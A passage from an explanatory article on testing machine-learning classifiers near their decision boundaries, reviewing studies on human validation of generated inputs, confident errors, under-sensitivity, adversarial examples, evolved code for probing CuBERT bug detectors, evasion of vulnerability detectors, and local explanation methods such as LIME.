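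Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024). They altered latent vectors until the classifier's decision changed, then asked 364 people to label the resulting images, with two people labelling each image. The table shows some results for the larger of two step sizes. The last column, computed from their counts, is the share of reported failures that were valid and kept their label.

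| Images | Generator | Reported failures | Valid | Valid with original label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| Digits | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| House numbers | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Pizza photographs | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
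| Pizza photographs | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

No generator was best in every case. For house numbers, the diffusion model produced the most failures but the fewest real errors, so a raw count of failures can be misleading. DeepJanus also did poorly on house numbers in the 2022 study. It drew them in black and white, and people judged 61% of the images valid but gave only 9% of those valid images their original label.

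People's answers can also show where the expected boundary lies. Weißl and colleagues asked people to select every class they recognised in images that Mimicry had moved toward a tie. For digits, people recognised the starting class in 46.0% of cases and the rival in 42.2%. This is consistent with the images being ambiguous to both people and the classifier, though the averages would look the same if half the images clearly showed one class and half the other. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 47.0% and 8.9%, so many of those images were near-ties only for the classifier.

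Human inspection remains common practice, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), though some researchers instead report the average distance between original and altered images. In 2026, Merabishvili and colleagues used an automatic filter to check their generated images for similarity to the original before human review. Reviewers still rejected more than half of the digits made without truncation, so the filter was a poor substitute for human inspection.

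Automated validators can reduce the work, but they may remove the wrong inputs. In the 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella tested two validators based on autoencoders. Each was trained to reproduce the classifier's training images and rejected any image that it reproduced badly. Their decisions matched human judgments 78% of the time overall. But on digits altered by the tool DeepXplore, people judged 75 of 93 images valid, and the better validator accepted only 15 of those 75, along with all 18 invalid ones. It rejected most of the images because DeepXplore had changed the black background that all the training digits share, yet readable digits on an unusual background might reveal a blind spot.

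*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes a method that combines several measures of image similarity, chooses which images people should label next, and learns from their labels. It reached an average accuracy of 97%, at least 12.9% better than two earlier validators for the same amount of manual work. A tester could use such a method to sort the easy cases and still have people check the images it rejects as unusual.

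### Confident errors

Careful labelling can't reveal errors that aren't in the sample. A classifier may be wrong about thousands of inputs it scores above 0.95, and none of them will appear in a sample drawn from scores between 0.45 and 0.55. These confident errors are often more harmful, because a team that sends only borderline inputs to a human reviewer will miss them.

In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) count an error as confident if its score is above a chosen limit. They argue that such errors cluster into blind spots because of biases in the training data. In one film review, changing "haphazard" to "thoughtless" made the classifier confidently misjudge whether the review was positive. If it erred because it has learned too little about criticism of a director's care, it should also fail on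 other reviews that make this criticism.

They tested this idea by asking people or a language model to explain why a confident error had occurred, suggest other possible causes, and write new examples to match. They then retrained the classifiers on those examples. Across three tasks and two classifiers, confident errors fell by an average of 22.37% with the language model's examples and 15.78% with people's, while accuracy stayed about the same. The reduction suggests that many of the errors had shared causes that someone could describe. This evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't know where the natural blind spots were, and extra training may have lowered the classifiers' confidence in general. In a preliminary test, they created blind spots deliberately, and the method found them.

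To look for confident errors, a tester should sample inputs with high scores and find those with the wrong label. Bayes-TrEx does this with a generator. With real data, most confident decisions are correct. If 1% are wrong, labelling 300 at random will reveal about three errors, too few to show a pattern. Labelling only the confident inputs on which a separately trained classifier disagrees requires fewer labels, but misses errors that both classifiers make. The tester should then check each suspected pattern on fresh examples.

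Some confident errors are still a short distance from the boundary, like the handwritten 8 that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network misclassified as a 3. A search that starts from correctly classified inputs and crosses the boundary, like the one in DeepJanus, can therefore find confident errors that a sample chosen by score would miss.

### Changes that the classifier ignores

A classifier can also fail by keeping its decision when a change to the input should alter it, which is called under-sensitivity. Suppose a programmer deletes the only check that prevents a division by zero in a function, and the code filter's score stays at 0.03. The filter has missed a fault, and both versions of the function score far from the threshold.

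Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed a way to find large changes that a classifier ignores. Their method, Level Set Traversal, starts with one image, such as a goose, and moves toward another, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the score for "goose" high. If Δ is the difference between the target and the current image, and g is the gradient of the classifier's loss for "goose", each step follows

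Δ − (Δ·g / ‖g‖²) g.

This removes the part of the change that would alter the score. The score can still drift because the boundary is curved, so the method also takes a small step to raise it again. The method stops if the score falls too far below its starting value.

The earlier classifier, with a logit of 2a + b − 3, shows how this works. The step from (0, 0), where the logit is −3, to the target (0, 5) is (0, 5), and the gradient is (2, 1). Removing the part of the step along the gradient leaves a step to (−2, 4), where the logit is still −3. With only two features, this point is some way from the target. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so removing one direction at each step leaves almost the whole change available.

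In the goose example, the final image looked like a terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose with very high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated this for every pair among five images from different classes, with similar results. The method also worked on an adversarially trained network, although faint traces of the original image were sometimes visible. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes, so it doesn't protect against this failure and can make it worse. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite earlier work on a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% under changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Changes within that limit can make a person see a different digit, and researchers used them to reduce the classifier's agreement with people to 60%.

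The terrier image could be a new kind of failure or only a terrier with an imperceptible disturbance. To find out, Balasubramanian and colleagues compared straight lines between images. Along the line from the original to the final image, the median score stayed close to 1. They also used an ordinary adversarial attack to make an image of another class score highly for "goose". Along the line from that image to a real goose, the score fell to nearly 0 in between. So the classifier is insensitive to the entire change from goose to terrier, not just its end result. However, most images along the line are overlays, and only those that people can label confidently count as errors.

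To find changes the classifier ignores, the tester should look for the largest change in the input that leaves the score steady, rather than the smallest change that moves it. For text and code, this means making edits that clearly change the correct label and selecting the ones that barely move the logit. People should label both versions to confirm that the correct label changed, because otherwise the edit isn't evidence of a blind spot.

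### Small pockets around ordinary inputs

The third gap concerns errors so close to an ordinary input that a person may not see the difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named these adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label, by minimising

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, wrong label)

with every pixel kept in its permitted range, and adjusting c until the change was as small as they could make it. They found such a change for every image they tried. Against one digit network, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. They described the errors as pockets that random sampling is unlikely to hit.

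*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measures how unlikely this is. The researchers trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found a successful attack for about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images, each change no longer than a set multiple of the attack's length.

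| Maximum length of random changes | Images with at least one changed decision |
|---|---|
| 2 times the attack | 0.17% |
| 5 times the attack | 2.57% |
| 10 times the attack | 40.57% |

With larger photographs and a standard network for 1,000 classes, only 2.5% of images changed class even at ten times the length.

A random change spreads over thousands of directions, and only a small part of it points toward the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the share of a random change's length that points in any one direction has a standard deviation of 1/√3072, or 0.018. If the boundary is flat and the random change is twice as long as the distance to it, half of that length must point at the boundary to reach it. That is about 28 standard deviations from the average, so it practically never happens. At ten times the distance, the change needs to be only 5.5 standard deviations from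 the average, and 2,000 tries would reach the boundary for about 3 images in 100,000. The real figure was 40.57%, so either the boundary is close in many directions at once, as Paiton and colleagues found, or the attacks were longer than necessary.

An image that passes a test with random noise may still be close to an error. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments, adding noise during training hardly reduced the success of attacks and caused a large drop in accuracy. Random changes to boundary inputs reveal little about ordinary inputs, because flips are easy to find at the boundary. From a point exactly on a flat boundary, half of all random directions lead to the other side.

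To find these pockets, the tester should look for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision on an input it classifies correctly and confidently. A gradient attack can search for this change directly, and *HopSkipJumpAttack* can do so using only the classifier's decisions. For text and code, the tester can sometimes test every input in a neighbourhood instead. If an input has 100 tokens and each has 50 permitted replacements, there are 5,000 single edits, and 2,000 random draws would cover about a third of them. With two edits there are over 12 million combinations, and 2,000 draws would cover less than 0.02%, so the tester again needs a guided search.

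How much these pockets matter depends on who supplies the inputs. A spammer can try many wordings until one gets through, so a pocket is a practical weakness even if random edits would almost never hit it. People addressing letters aren't trying to fool the camera that reads the postcodes, so its tester may learn more from unusual handwriting.

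## Evolving programs to the threshold and mutating them

A tester can't query a point halfway between two programs, so one way to guide the search is to use an evolutionary algorithm. It scores a group of candidates, keeps the best, recombines and alters them, and repeats. Saletta and Ferretti (2022), in *A Grammar-based Evolutionary Approach for Assessing Deep Neural Source Code Classifiers*, used one to build Python functions that score close to 0.5. They then changed specific kinds of token in these functions to find which affected the score most.

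They tested three versions of CuBERT, each fine-tuned to detect one kind of bug:

- Variable misuse: the function uses one of its variables where another belongs.
- Wrong operator: the function contains, for example, a plus where a minus belongs.
- Swapped operands: the function computes, for example, b − a instead of a − b.

CuBERT's developers made the training data by injecting one bug into a copy of each sound function. *Learning and Evaluating Contextual Embedding of Source Code* reports accuracies between 92% and 95% for these three tasks on test functions made the same way. A high score probably means "sound" rather than "faulty". Saletta and Ferretti don't say which, but they call scores up to 0.5 negative, and CuBERT's developers use "negative" for faulty examples.

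### Encoding a program as grammar choices

A grammar describes a programming language as a set of placeholders and the options that can replace each one. Saletta's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence for Program Comprehension*, which also describes the study, explains the encoding with a tiny grammar. An expression is either "expression operator expression" (option 0) or a variable (option 1). An operator is one of four symbols, the first two being + and −, and a variable is x, y or z.

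The older method, grammatical evolution, stores a program as one list of integers. At each step it divides the next integer by the number of options and uses the remainder to choose. The list 14, 7, 5, 12, 3, 9 gives z+x:

| Integer | Placeholder | Options | Remainder | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Expression | 2 | 0 | Expression operator expression |
| 7 | First expression | 2 | 1 | Variable |
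| 5 | Variable | 3 | 2 | z |
| 12 | Operator | 4 | 0 | + |
| 3 | Second expression | 2 | 1 | Variable |
| 9 | Variable | 3 | 0 | x |

*Probabilistic Grammatical Evolution* (2021) mentions two common criticisms of this encoding. It is redundant, since starting the list with 16 instead of 14 gives the same program. It also has low locality, meaning a small change to the list can change the program a lot. If the list starts with 15, the whole expression becomes a single variable, the 7 selects y, and the last four integers have no effect. This makes the encoding poorly suited to measuring the effect of a small edit.

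Structured grammatical evolution keeps a separate list of integers for each kind of placeholder. For z+x, the expression list is 0, 1, 1, the operator list is 0, and the variable list is 2, 0. Changing the operator's 0 to 1 gives z−x and changes nothing else. *Evolution of Scikit-Learn Pipelines with Dynamic Structured Grammatical Evolution* (2020) contrasts this with the older encoding, in which changing one integer can easily affect every later choice. Saletta and Ferretti used a dynamic version, which can also handle rules that refer to themselves, like option 0 for expressions. To mutate only the variable names in a function, they change integers only in the variable list.

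### Evolving functions toward 0.5

The grammar covers a very small part of Python. A function has two parameters, x and y, and can contain only assignments, integer arithmetic, if statements, while loops and return statements.

Each run evolves a population of 50 functions for 50 generations. The 10 best functions survive unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm chooses each parent by drawing three functions at random and taking the best. It recombines parents with probability 0.9 and mutates with probability 0.1. To get boundary inputs, it minimises |0.5 − v|, where v is the score. In other runs it maximises or minimises v.

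Saletta and Ferretti ran the algorithm ten times for each of these three goals on each classifier, for 90 runs in all. The algorithm reached every goal, but a score of 0.5 seemed to take the most generations. One run scores up to about 2,500 functions, far more than the 20 or so queries that bisection needs for numeric inputs. But the search uses only scores, and every function it produces follows the grammar.

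A function can follow the grammar and still make no sense. One published example starts by adding 6 to y. Its first loop runs only while y differs from itself, which is never true for an integer. Its second loop begins with a return statement, so the seven lines after it can't run either. Nine of the 13 lines in the body can never run, and the function has no discernible purpose.

The functions that evolved toward a score of 0 were longer than those that evolved toward 1. Saletta saw a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with a detector of vulnerable C code. Functions evolved to look vulnerable had fewer than 100 characters, while those evolved to look safe were always much longer. Length or structure may therefore affect the score, but the mutations in the next stage can't test this because they leave the structure unchanged.

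### Mutating one kind of token at a time

The second stage starts from ten evolved functions per classifier, all with scores very close to 0.5. In the first test, Saletta and Ferretti made ten variants of each function in a single step. They chose which kinds of token could change, and each token of those kinds changed with probability one half. The table gives the average change in score.

| Tokens that could change | Variable misuse | Swapped operands | Wrong operator |
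|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 0.445 | 0.274 | 0.146 |
| Arithmetic operators | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.259 |
| Both of these, integers and comparison operators | 0.470 | 0.379 | 0.335 |

The second test takes up to five steps and selects among the variants. At each step, the algorithm keeps the three functions with the highest scores, or the lowest if it is aiming for 0. It makes four copies of each and changes one token of the chosen kind in every copy. The "operands" in the table are the grammar's atoms, which can be variables or integers in the published examples.

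| Token that could change | Variable misuse | Swapped operands | Wrong operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operands | 0.273 | 0.173 | 0.052 |
| Integers | 0.148 | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| Variable names | 0.352 | 0.225 | 0.085 |
| Arithmetic operators | 0.214 | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| Comparison operators | 0.223 | 0.020 | 0.202 |

Saletta and Ferretti conclude that the first two classifiers are most sensitive to operands and variable names, and that the wrong-operator classifier is most sensitive to comparison operators. They expected variable names to matter for variable misuse. They found it somewhat unexpected that comparison operators mattered more than arithmetic ones for the wrong-operator task, and suggest this may indicate a bias in training. They also note that changing integers mostly didn't affect the classification, which seems correct.

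One published example of the second test shows seven versions of a short function, which sets w to 2 and z to 3 and then computes a last line. Four of the versions form a chain in which each differs from the previous one by a single token:

1. x=z-y
2. x=z-x
3. x=z+x
4. y=z+x

The researchers highlight a path through the seven versions that starts near 0.5 and ends near 0. One version scores 0.4825, and the other six score within 0.02 of 0 or 1 (0.9803, 0.9948, 0.9974, 0.0078, 0.0042 and 0.0018). A single edit therefore took the score from the threshold to near certainty, so this function has a boundary distance of one token. Because the score changes so sharply around this function, 0.4825 doesn't suggest that the classifier is unsure about similar functions.

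### How far the averages support a ranking

A score that starts at 0.5 can move by at most 0.5. For the variable-misuse classifier, the average one-step change was 0.445 when only variable names could change and 0.470 when all four kinds of token could, or 89% and 94% of the maximum. Even if every edit had moved the logit by 7, the average would have been only 0.499. The other kinds of token could therefore have a large effect despite adding just 0.025 to the average, because the score was already close to its maximum change.

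The number of edits also differed between kinds of token. The long example function has 14 variable names in its body but only 4 arithmetic operators. Editing each with probability one half changes seven names and two operators on average, and the published variants have exactly these numbers of edits. Suppose every edit adds 1 to the logit. A function with six names and two operators would get three name edits and one operator edit on average. Three edits would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.953, and one would raise it to 0.731, so names would appear about twice as influential even though each edit had the same effect.

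The second test is closer to a fair comparison because it changes one token at a time. But the paper doesn't define its averages clearly. The table's caption describes an average over several possible steps, while the discussion refers to the change from a single step. This matters because later steps start from functions that have already moved away from 0.5. If a kind of token pushes the score to 0.999 in the first step, further steps in the same direction can add almost nothing, and an average over all five steps wouldn't show how quickly it worked.

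The two tests also give different results for the wrong-operator classifier. In the first, arithmetic operators have a larger effect than variable names (0.259 compared with 0.146). In the second, operators have a smaller effect (0.062) than both variable names (0.085) and integers (0.084). Unequal numbers of edits probably don't explain the reversal. If the other functions resemble the long example, names had more edits than operators in the first test, so they should have had the larger effect there. The reversal could come from selecting variants in the second test or from chance.

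Saletta and Ferretti give no confidence intervals for these averages, so readers can't rule out chance. Each average in the first test covers 100 variants, but they come from only ten functions, and variants of the same function may respond alike. If they do, the standard error of the difference between 0.259 and 0.146 could be around 0.11, about as large as the difference itself. The published pseudocode also empties the list of variants before adding each new one. If the actual program did the same, the sample would contain only one variant per function.

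The ranking for variable misuse is more convincing, because variable names have the largest effect of any single kind of token in both tests. The same is true for swapped operands.

The finding about comparison operators comes only from the second test, since the first never changed those operators on their own. It is also less surprising than Saletta and Ferretti suggest. CuBERT's developers created wrong-operator bugs by replacing an operator with another from the same group. Of the 17 operators they used, 8 are comparisons and 5 are arithmetic. The training data therefore contained both kinds of bug, and the classifier should respond to both. The power operator, `**`, appears in some of the mutated functions but isn't among the 17, so some arithmetic edits introduced an operator that the injected bugs never used.

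Changing comparison operators moved this classifier's score by only 0.020, even though CuBERT's developers created bugs by swapping the operands of these operators, and replacing < with > has the same effect as such a swap. The classifier may have a blind spot here, or the evolved functions may have contained few comparisons, since the short example above contains none.

### Whether the correct answer stays the same

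An edit reveals an error only if the tester knows the correct label before and after it. Saletta and Ferretti acknowledge that correct labels are hard to establish for functions with no purpose, and they say adversarial examples are not their focus. They still claim that their method can find adversarial examples where the correct labels are known, and that the permitted changes guarantee a function stays in its true class. In the thesis, Saletta repeats the claim without the condition about known labels.

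The guarantee doesn't hold for most of these edits. CuBERT's developers injected variable-misuse bugs by replacing one variable with another, and wrong-operator bugs by replacing one operator with another. The mutations make similar replacements, so the classifier may be right to change its decision.

In one published variant of the long function, the first line changes from `y=y+6` to `div_=rem_+6`. The function never defines `rem_`, so Python would stop there with an error. A bug detector that changes its decision after this edit may well be right. It may also be reacting to a kind of bug absent from its training data, because CuBERT's developers only swapped in variables that the function defines.

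Integers are the best place in these results to look for real errors, because changing a constant shouldn't affect whether a function misuses a variable. Yet the variable-misuse classifier's score moved by an average of 0.148 when only integers changed. A tester could change constants in real functions and check whether the decision flips.

### Edits that keep the label

The same research group later started from real programs and used edits that preserve their behaviour. In *Evolutionary Approaches for Adversarial Attacks on Neural Source Code Classifiers*, Mercuri, Saletta and Ferretti (2023) evolved variants of 1,133 C functions to make a memory-error detector classify vulnerable code as safe. One kind of edit renames an identifier everywhere in the function, and the other adds code under a condition that is never true. A vulnerable function stays vulnerable after either edit, so classifying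 it as safe is an error.

The search aimed for a score below 0.1, well below the 0.5 threshold. It reversed 90% to 100% of the decisions, even in the worst of three runs for each setting.

| Edit | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|
| Renaming with about 450,000 English words | 96.1% to 100% |
| Renaming with about 30 words, many related to security | 99.7% to 100% |
| Adding harmless code that never runs | 90% to 99.5% |
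| Adding vulnerable code that never runs | 90% to 99.6% |

In the second setting, names such as "out_of_bounds" appeared most often in the successful variants. Mercuri and colleagues conclude that the detector is particularly sensitive to security terms. But ordinary English words worked almost as well, so the results are stronger evidence that names matter in general than that security terms do in particular. Because the search ran for up to 200 generations and selected the variants with the lowest scores, it shows that some renaming can fool the detector, but not how much a typical renaming matters.

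Evolved code can also change a detector's output when it is inserted into real programs. In the experiment with C code, Saletta evolved fragments inside individual functions and then added them to other functions after the final return statement, where they never run. The detector then flagged 83% of sound functions, up from 5%, and 30% of vulnerable functions, down from 76%.

Another approach builds the label into the grammar. Ferretti and Saletta (2022), in *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?*, fine-tuned CuBERT to detect two kinds of flaw in Java, including division by zero. For vulnerable programs, they added grammar rules that always produce the flaw, so evolution couldn't remove it. The programs still made no sense and might not compile, so the labels are assumptions. As a control, Ferretti and Saletta assigned a meaningless property to Java methods at random and checked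 that their measure of the classifier's sensitivity to it came out at about 50%, as chance would predict. A tester who measures sensitivity to edits needs a similar baseline, such as changes to spacing that don't affect what a program does.

### Robust to harmless edits, but blind to the flaw

A test made up only of label-preserving edits can make a poor classifier look robust, because a classifier that ignores every edit also ignores the harmless ones. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Are We Learning the Right Features?* by using two kinds of edit, one that keeps a known vulnerability in the program and one that removes it. For example, if a program reserves only 10 bytes for ten integers, multiplying the 10 by the size of an integer removes the vulnerability.

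The researchers applied these edits to programs with ten common kinds of vulnerability and tested five deep learning detectors. After about 84% of the edits that removed the vulnerability, the detectors still reported one, so their original decisions had mostly not relied on the flaw itself. Testing only edits that kept the vulnerability would have made the detectors look reliable, because only about 2% of those edits changed a prediction. The researchers checked the edits by hand in 363 files, so the result doesn't depend entirely on an automatic rule for what counts as vulnerable.

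Das and colleagues also added irrelevant code, such as print statements, unused variables and conditions that are never true. This did reduce recall, the share of vulnerable programs that a detector finds, by up to 29% for detectors that analyse a program as a graph. These detectors replace variable names with generic symbols, but they were still sensitive to other irrelevant features.

A tester can score each pair of programs as a unit, as Gardner and colleagues did with edited texts. *VISION* (2025) does this with programs that differ by a small change to the flaw, so a detector that labels both vulnerable gets no credit for the pair.

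Even a correct decision can depend on irrelevant code. *UntrustVul* (2025) cites several studies in which models learned to associate vulnerabilities with identifiers, coding style or comments. It treats an alert as untrustworthy if the lines that contributed most to it are unrelated to the vulnerability, even when the function is vulnerable.

### How much names matter

Names often help a classifier, because programmers usually choose names that describe what the code does. An effect of names on the score is therefore not enough to show a fault. A tester also has to check how the classifier scores code whose names are missing or wrong.

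*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of renaming code without changing its behavior, including using similar names, placeholders such as var0, and names from an unrelated program. Placeholders remove information, while names from another program suggest a different meaning, so comparing the two separates the effect of losing a helpful clue from that of a misleading one.

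The models generally performed worse as names became less informative or misleading, and their answers often followed the misleading names. The effect was smaller when the models had to infer a type that was clear from the nearby code. The tasks included summarising and completing code but not detecting bugs, though the method would work just as well on a bug detector. The models, such as GPT-4o mini, are well behind the current frontier, so the effect may differ in size in newer ones.

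The value of names can also depend on where the code comes from. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) tested simple detectors on functions with renamed identifiers. With a random split of the data, renaming made the detectors worse at ranking vulnerable functions above safe ones. When detectors trained on FFmpeg ranked functions from another project, QEMU, renaming slightly improved the ranking. Names that are useful clues in one project can mislead a detector in another, so a tester should report results for each project separately.

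The same experiments showed that renaming can sharply change measures tied to a fixed threshold, even when it changes the ranking more smoothly. This could happen if renaming shifts many scores in the same direction, so that many functions cross the threshold but stay in much the same order.

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino et al., 2026) found a related difference in eight code models. Simple classifiers using the models' internal representations could reliably tell which of two paired C programs was riskier, but they were much less accurate at deciding whether a single program was vulnerable. The representations of vulnerable and safe programs overlapped too much for one dividing line to separate them well. A tester who compares each edited program with its original avoids much of this overlap, because the rest of the program stays the same.

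### A better way to measure sensitivity

These studies suggest several changes to Saletta and Ferretti's design. The most important is to use real programs with known labels. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) trained a CuBERT classifier to detect variable misuse, and it was almost perfect on injected bugs. Recall fell by 56% when real bugs from GitHub replaced the injected ones. Precision fell to 3% once the data also included enough sound code to imitate real projects, so about 97 of every 100 alerts were false. A classifier's behaviour on artificial functions may therefore reveal little about how it handles real ones.

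He and colleagues' data include 1,309 functions with real variable-misuse bugs and 1,719 with wrong operators. They found these bugs by comparing versions of files in the projects' histories, so a tester could pair a faulty function with its corrected version. The test could then proceed as follows:

1. Choose 200 functions that contain every kind of token under test. Take half of them from those with logits near the threshold and half from those with confident scores, and include both sound and faulty functions in each half.
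2. Make ten variants of each function for each kind of token, changing exactly one token in each variant. Add ten variants with neutral changes as a baseline.
3. Separate edits that should keep the label from those that should change it, and have programmers check a random sample.
4. Record the change in logit for every edit, including its direction.
5. Average the changes within each function first, then across functions, and calculate an interval for each average.

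If zᵢ is the logit of function i and zᵢⱼ is the logit of its variant j, the average size of the effect for one kind of token is

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ |zᵢⱼ − zᵢ|,

where N is the number of functions and m is the number of variants of each. Every function counts equally, and a kind of token gains no advantage from appearing more often. With four kinds of token and the baseline, the test needs 10,000 variants and 200 originals. This is about as many queries as four of Saletta and Ferretti's evolutionary runs.

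Because the absolute value hides direction, the tester should also average the signed changes. The logit should move toward "faulty" when an edit introduces a bug and barely move when an edit only renames a variable consistently. A kind of token can have a large S because the classifier detects real bugs, reacts to harmless changes, or both. Separating the bug-introducing edits from the harmless ones shows which.

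The confidence interval should reflect the number of functions, not the number of variants. If the average effect varies between functions with a standard deviation of 2 logits, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 logits with 10 functions and 0.28 with 200. Functions from the same project may resemble one another, so a tester who calculates intervals by resampling should resample whole projects.

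Logits matter most when the tester compares functions at different distances from the threshold, because scores exaggerate effects near 0.5. Counting flipped decisions also exaggerates effects near the threshold. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that information outside the code, such as who wrote it, can change a language model's decision about whether the code is vulnerable. Decisions generally changed more often for flaws that require reasoning about how a program runs than for flaws with an obvious pattern. The researchers suggest that the model's judgements of the first kind of flaw are closer to the decision boundary. If so, the information might shift the logit equally for both kinds and still flip more decisions for the first. Measuring the logits would show whether the model is more sensitive to outside information when judging the first kind or only closer to the threshold.

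The confident functions show whether a result from the boundary applies more widely. If comparison operators have a large effect in both groups, they are a salient feature for the classifier in general. If the effect is large only near the threshold, the tester should report them as salient only for close decisions.

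## Fitting a local explanation from boundary points

A tester can find what a classifier is sensitive to by editing one kind of feature at a time, as in the tests on program code. With numeric inputs, the tester can also use the direction perpendicular to the boundary, either by reading it at a single boundary point or by fitting a simple model to many points and reading its coefficients.

### The closest flip point

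Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call any point on the decision boundary a flip point. For an input x, they find the closest flip point x̂ by solving

minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to score(x̂) = 0.5.

With more than two classes, they can solve this separately for each rival class. Extra conditions can keep pixel values in range or allow exactly one value per category.

Such a search can miss a closer point. But when Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tried algorithms from three software packages and one of their own on their network for ships and planes, the algorithms almost always reached the same point. If an ordinary search fails, they alter the network so that x lies on the boundary, then change it back in up to ten steps and follow the flip point as it moves. On a 2017 laptop, a search took less than a second for an image and about five seconds for a census record with categories.

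The difference x̂ − x ranks the features by how much each one changes. For one malignant tumour in a breast-cancer dataset, the standard errors of texture and of fractal dimension changed most. To rank features over a whole dataset, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary collect the differences for all inputs and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the differences vary most. For ships that a network had misclassified as planes, the pixels with the largest weights often contained the ship's prow. Standard PCA subtracts the average difference first, so it can miss a feature that changes by the same amount for every input, and a tester should check the average as well.

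Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, also restrict the search to one feature or a few. For one applicant in a credit dataset, no single feature of the 20 could change the decision from bad risk to good risk, but 29 of the 190 pairs could. In another dataset, the classifier predicted that a woman with a credit card bill of $3,913 would default. With her other features fixed, the prediction didn't change until the bill was lowered to −$2,310,000, although someone who owes nothing can't default.

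A restricted search can reveal an effect that is hard to see in the score. A classifier gave a 25-year-old Black man a score of 0.9989 for low income, and changing his race moved the score by at most 0.0007. At such a high score, a change of that size can amount to between 0.5 and 1 on the logit scale. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary held the man's education at 11th grade, the closest flip point was at age 41.9. When they also changed his race to Asian, it was at age 32.4.

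Overlapping features make any such ranking harder to interpret. A network trained on all 23 features of the first credit dataset was most sensitive to three that were nearly redundant. A similar network trained without those three was more accurate on test data (72.90% compared with 70.79%). When several features carry the same information, a network can divide its weight among them in many ways, so a high rank for one of them is weak evidence of which information is necessary.

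Yousefzadeh and O'Leary distrust linear fits because the boundaries they examined were curved. If a boundary were flat, every point on a line between two flip points would score 0.5, but the scores they plotted along such lines did not stay at 0.5. Also, the farther an image was from its closest flip point, the farther the gradient at the image tended to point away from that flip point.

This is good evidence against using one flat surface to describe a large part of the boundary, but weaker evidence against a linear fit in a small region. If the boundary is smooth and there are no other constraints, the direction to the closest flip point is perpendicular to the boundary at that point, so it is itself a linear description of the boundary. That description is exact at the flip point but may be wrong a short distance away.

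### Where to centre the sample

The best-known linear fit takes its sample around the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as LIME:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as the words of a text or patches of an image, and make copies with random parts removed.
2. Get the classifier's score for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
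4. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a few parts, and read its coefficients.

LIME can find a bad feature without locating the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. One explanation gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. But Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the input.

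For tabular data, LIME draws records from across the dataset and relies on the weights to make the fit local. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that features important across the dataset then obscure those important near one input. They tested LIME on two interlocking crescents of points. The boundaries it fitted near three inputs had similar slopes, even though the classifier's boundary ran in a different direction near each one.

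One proposed method centres the sample on the boundary rather than on the input. It searches in growing spheres around the input until it finds a point with a different decision, then samples evenly around that point and fits a linear model there. The sample therefore contains both decisions even if the input is far from the boundary.

Laugel and colleagues measured how well each fit agreed with the classifier in a small ball around the original input. The table gives the average AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

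| Dataset | LIME | LIME with narrower weights | Sample centred on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the crescents, narrower weights were almost as good as moving the sample. On the other datasets, moving the sample helped much more.

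A sample centred on the boundary can still be too wide. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, took 50 points with scores between 0.49 and 0.51 on a similar crescent dataset, sampled around each by adding noise, and fitted a logistic regression to each sample. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, so only 4.3% of the sample lay within 0.3 of the centre. The average squared difference between the regression's and the classifier's scores was 0.054 over the whole sample but 0.109 within that distance. At the boundary points, the regression's score differed from the classifier's by 0.19 on average.

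### ABLE: attacking across the boundary and back

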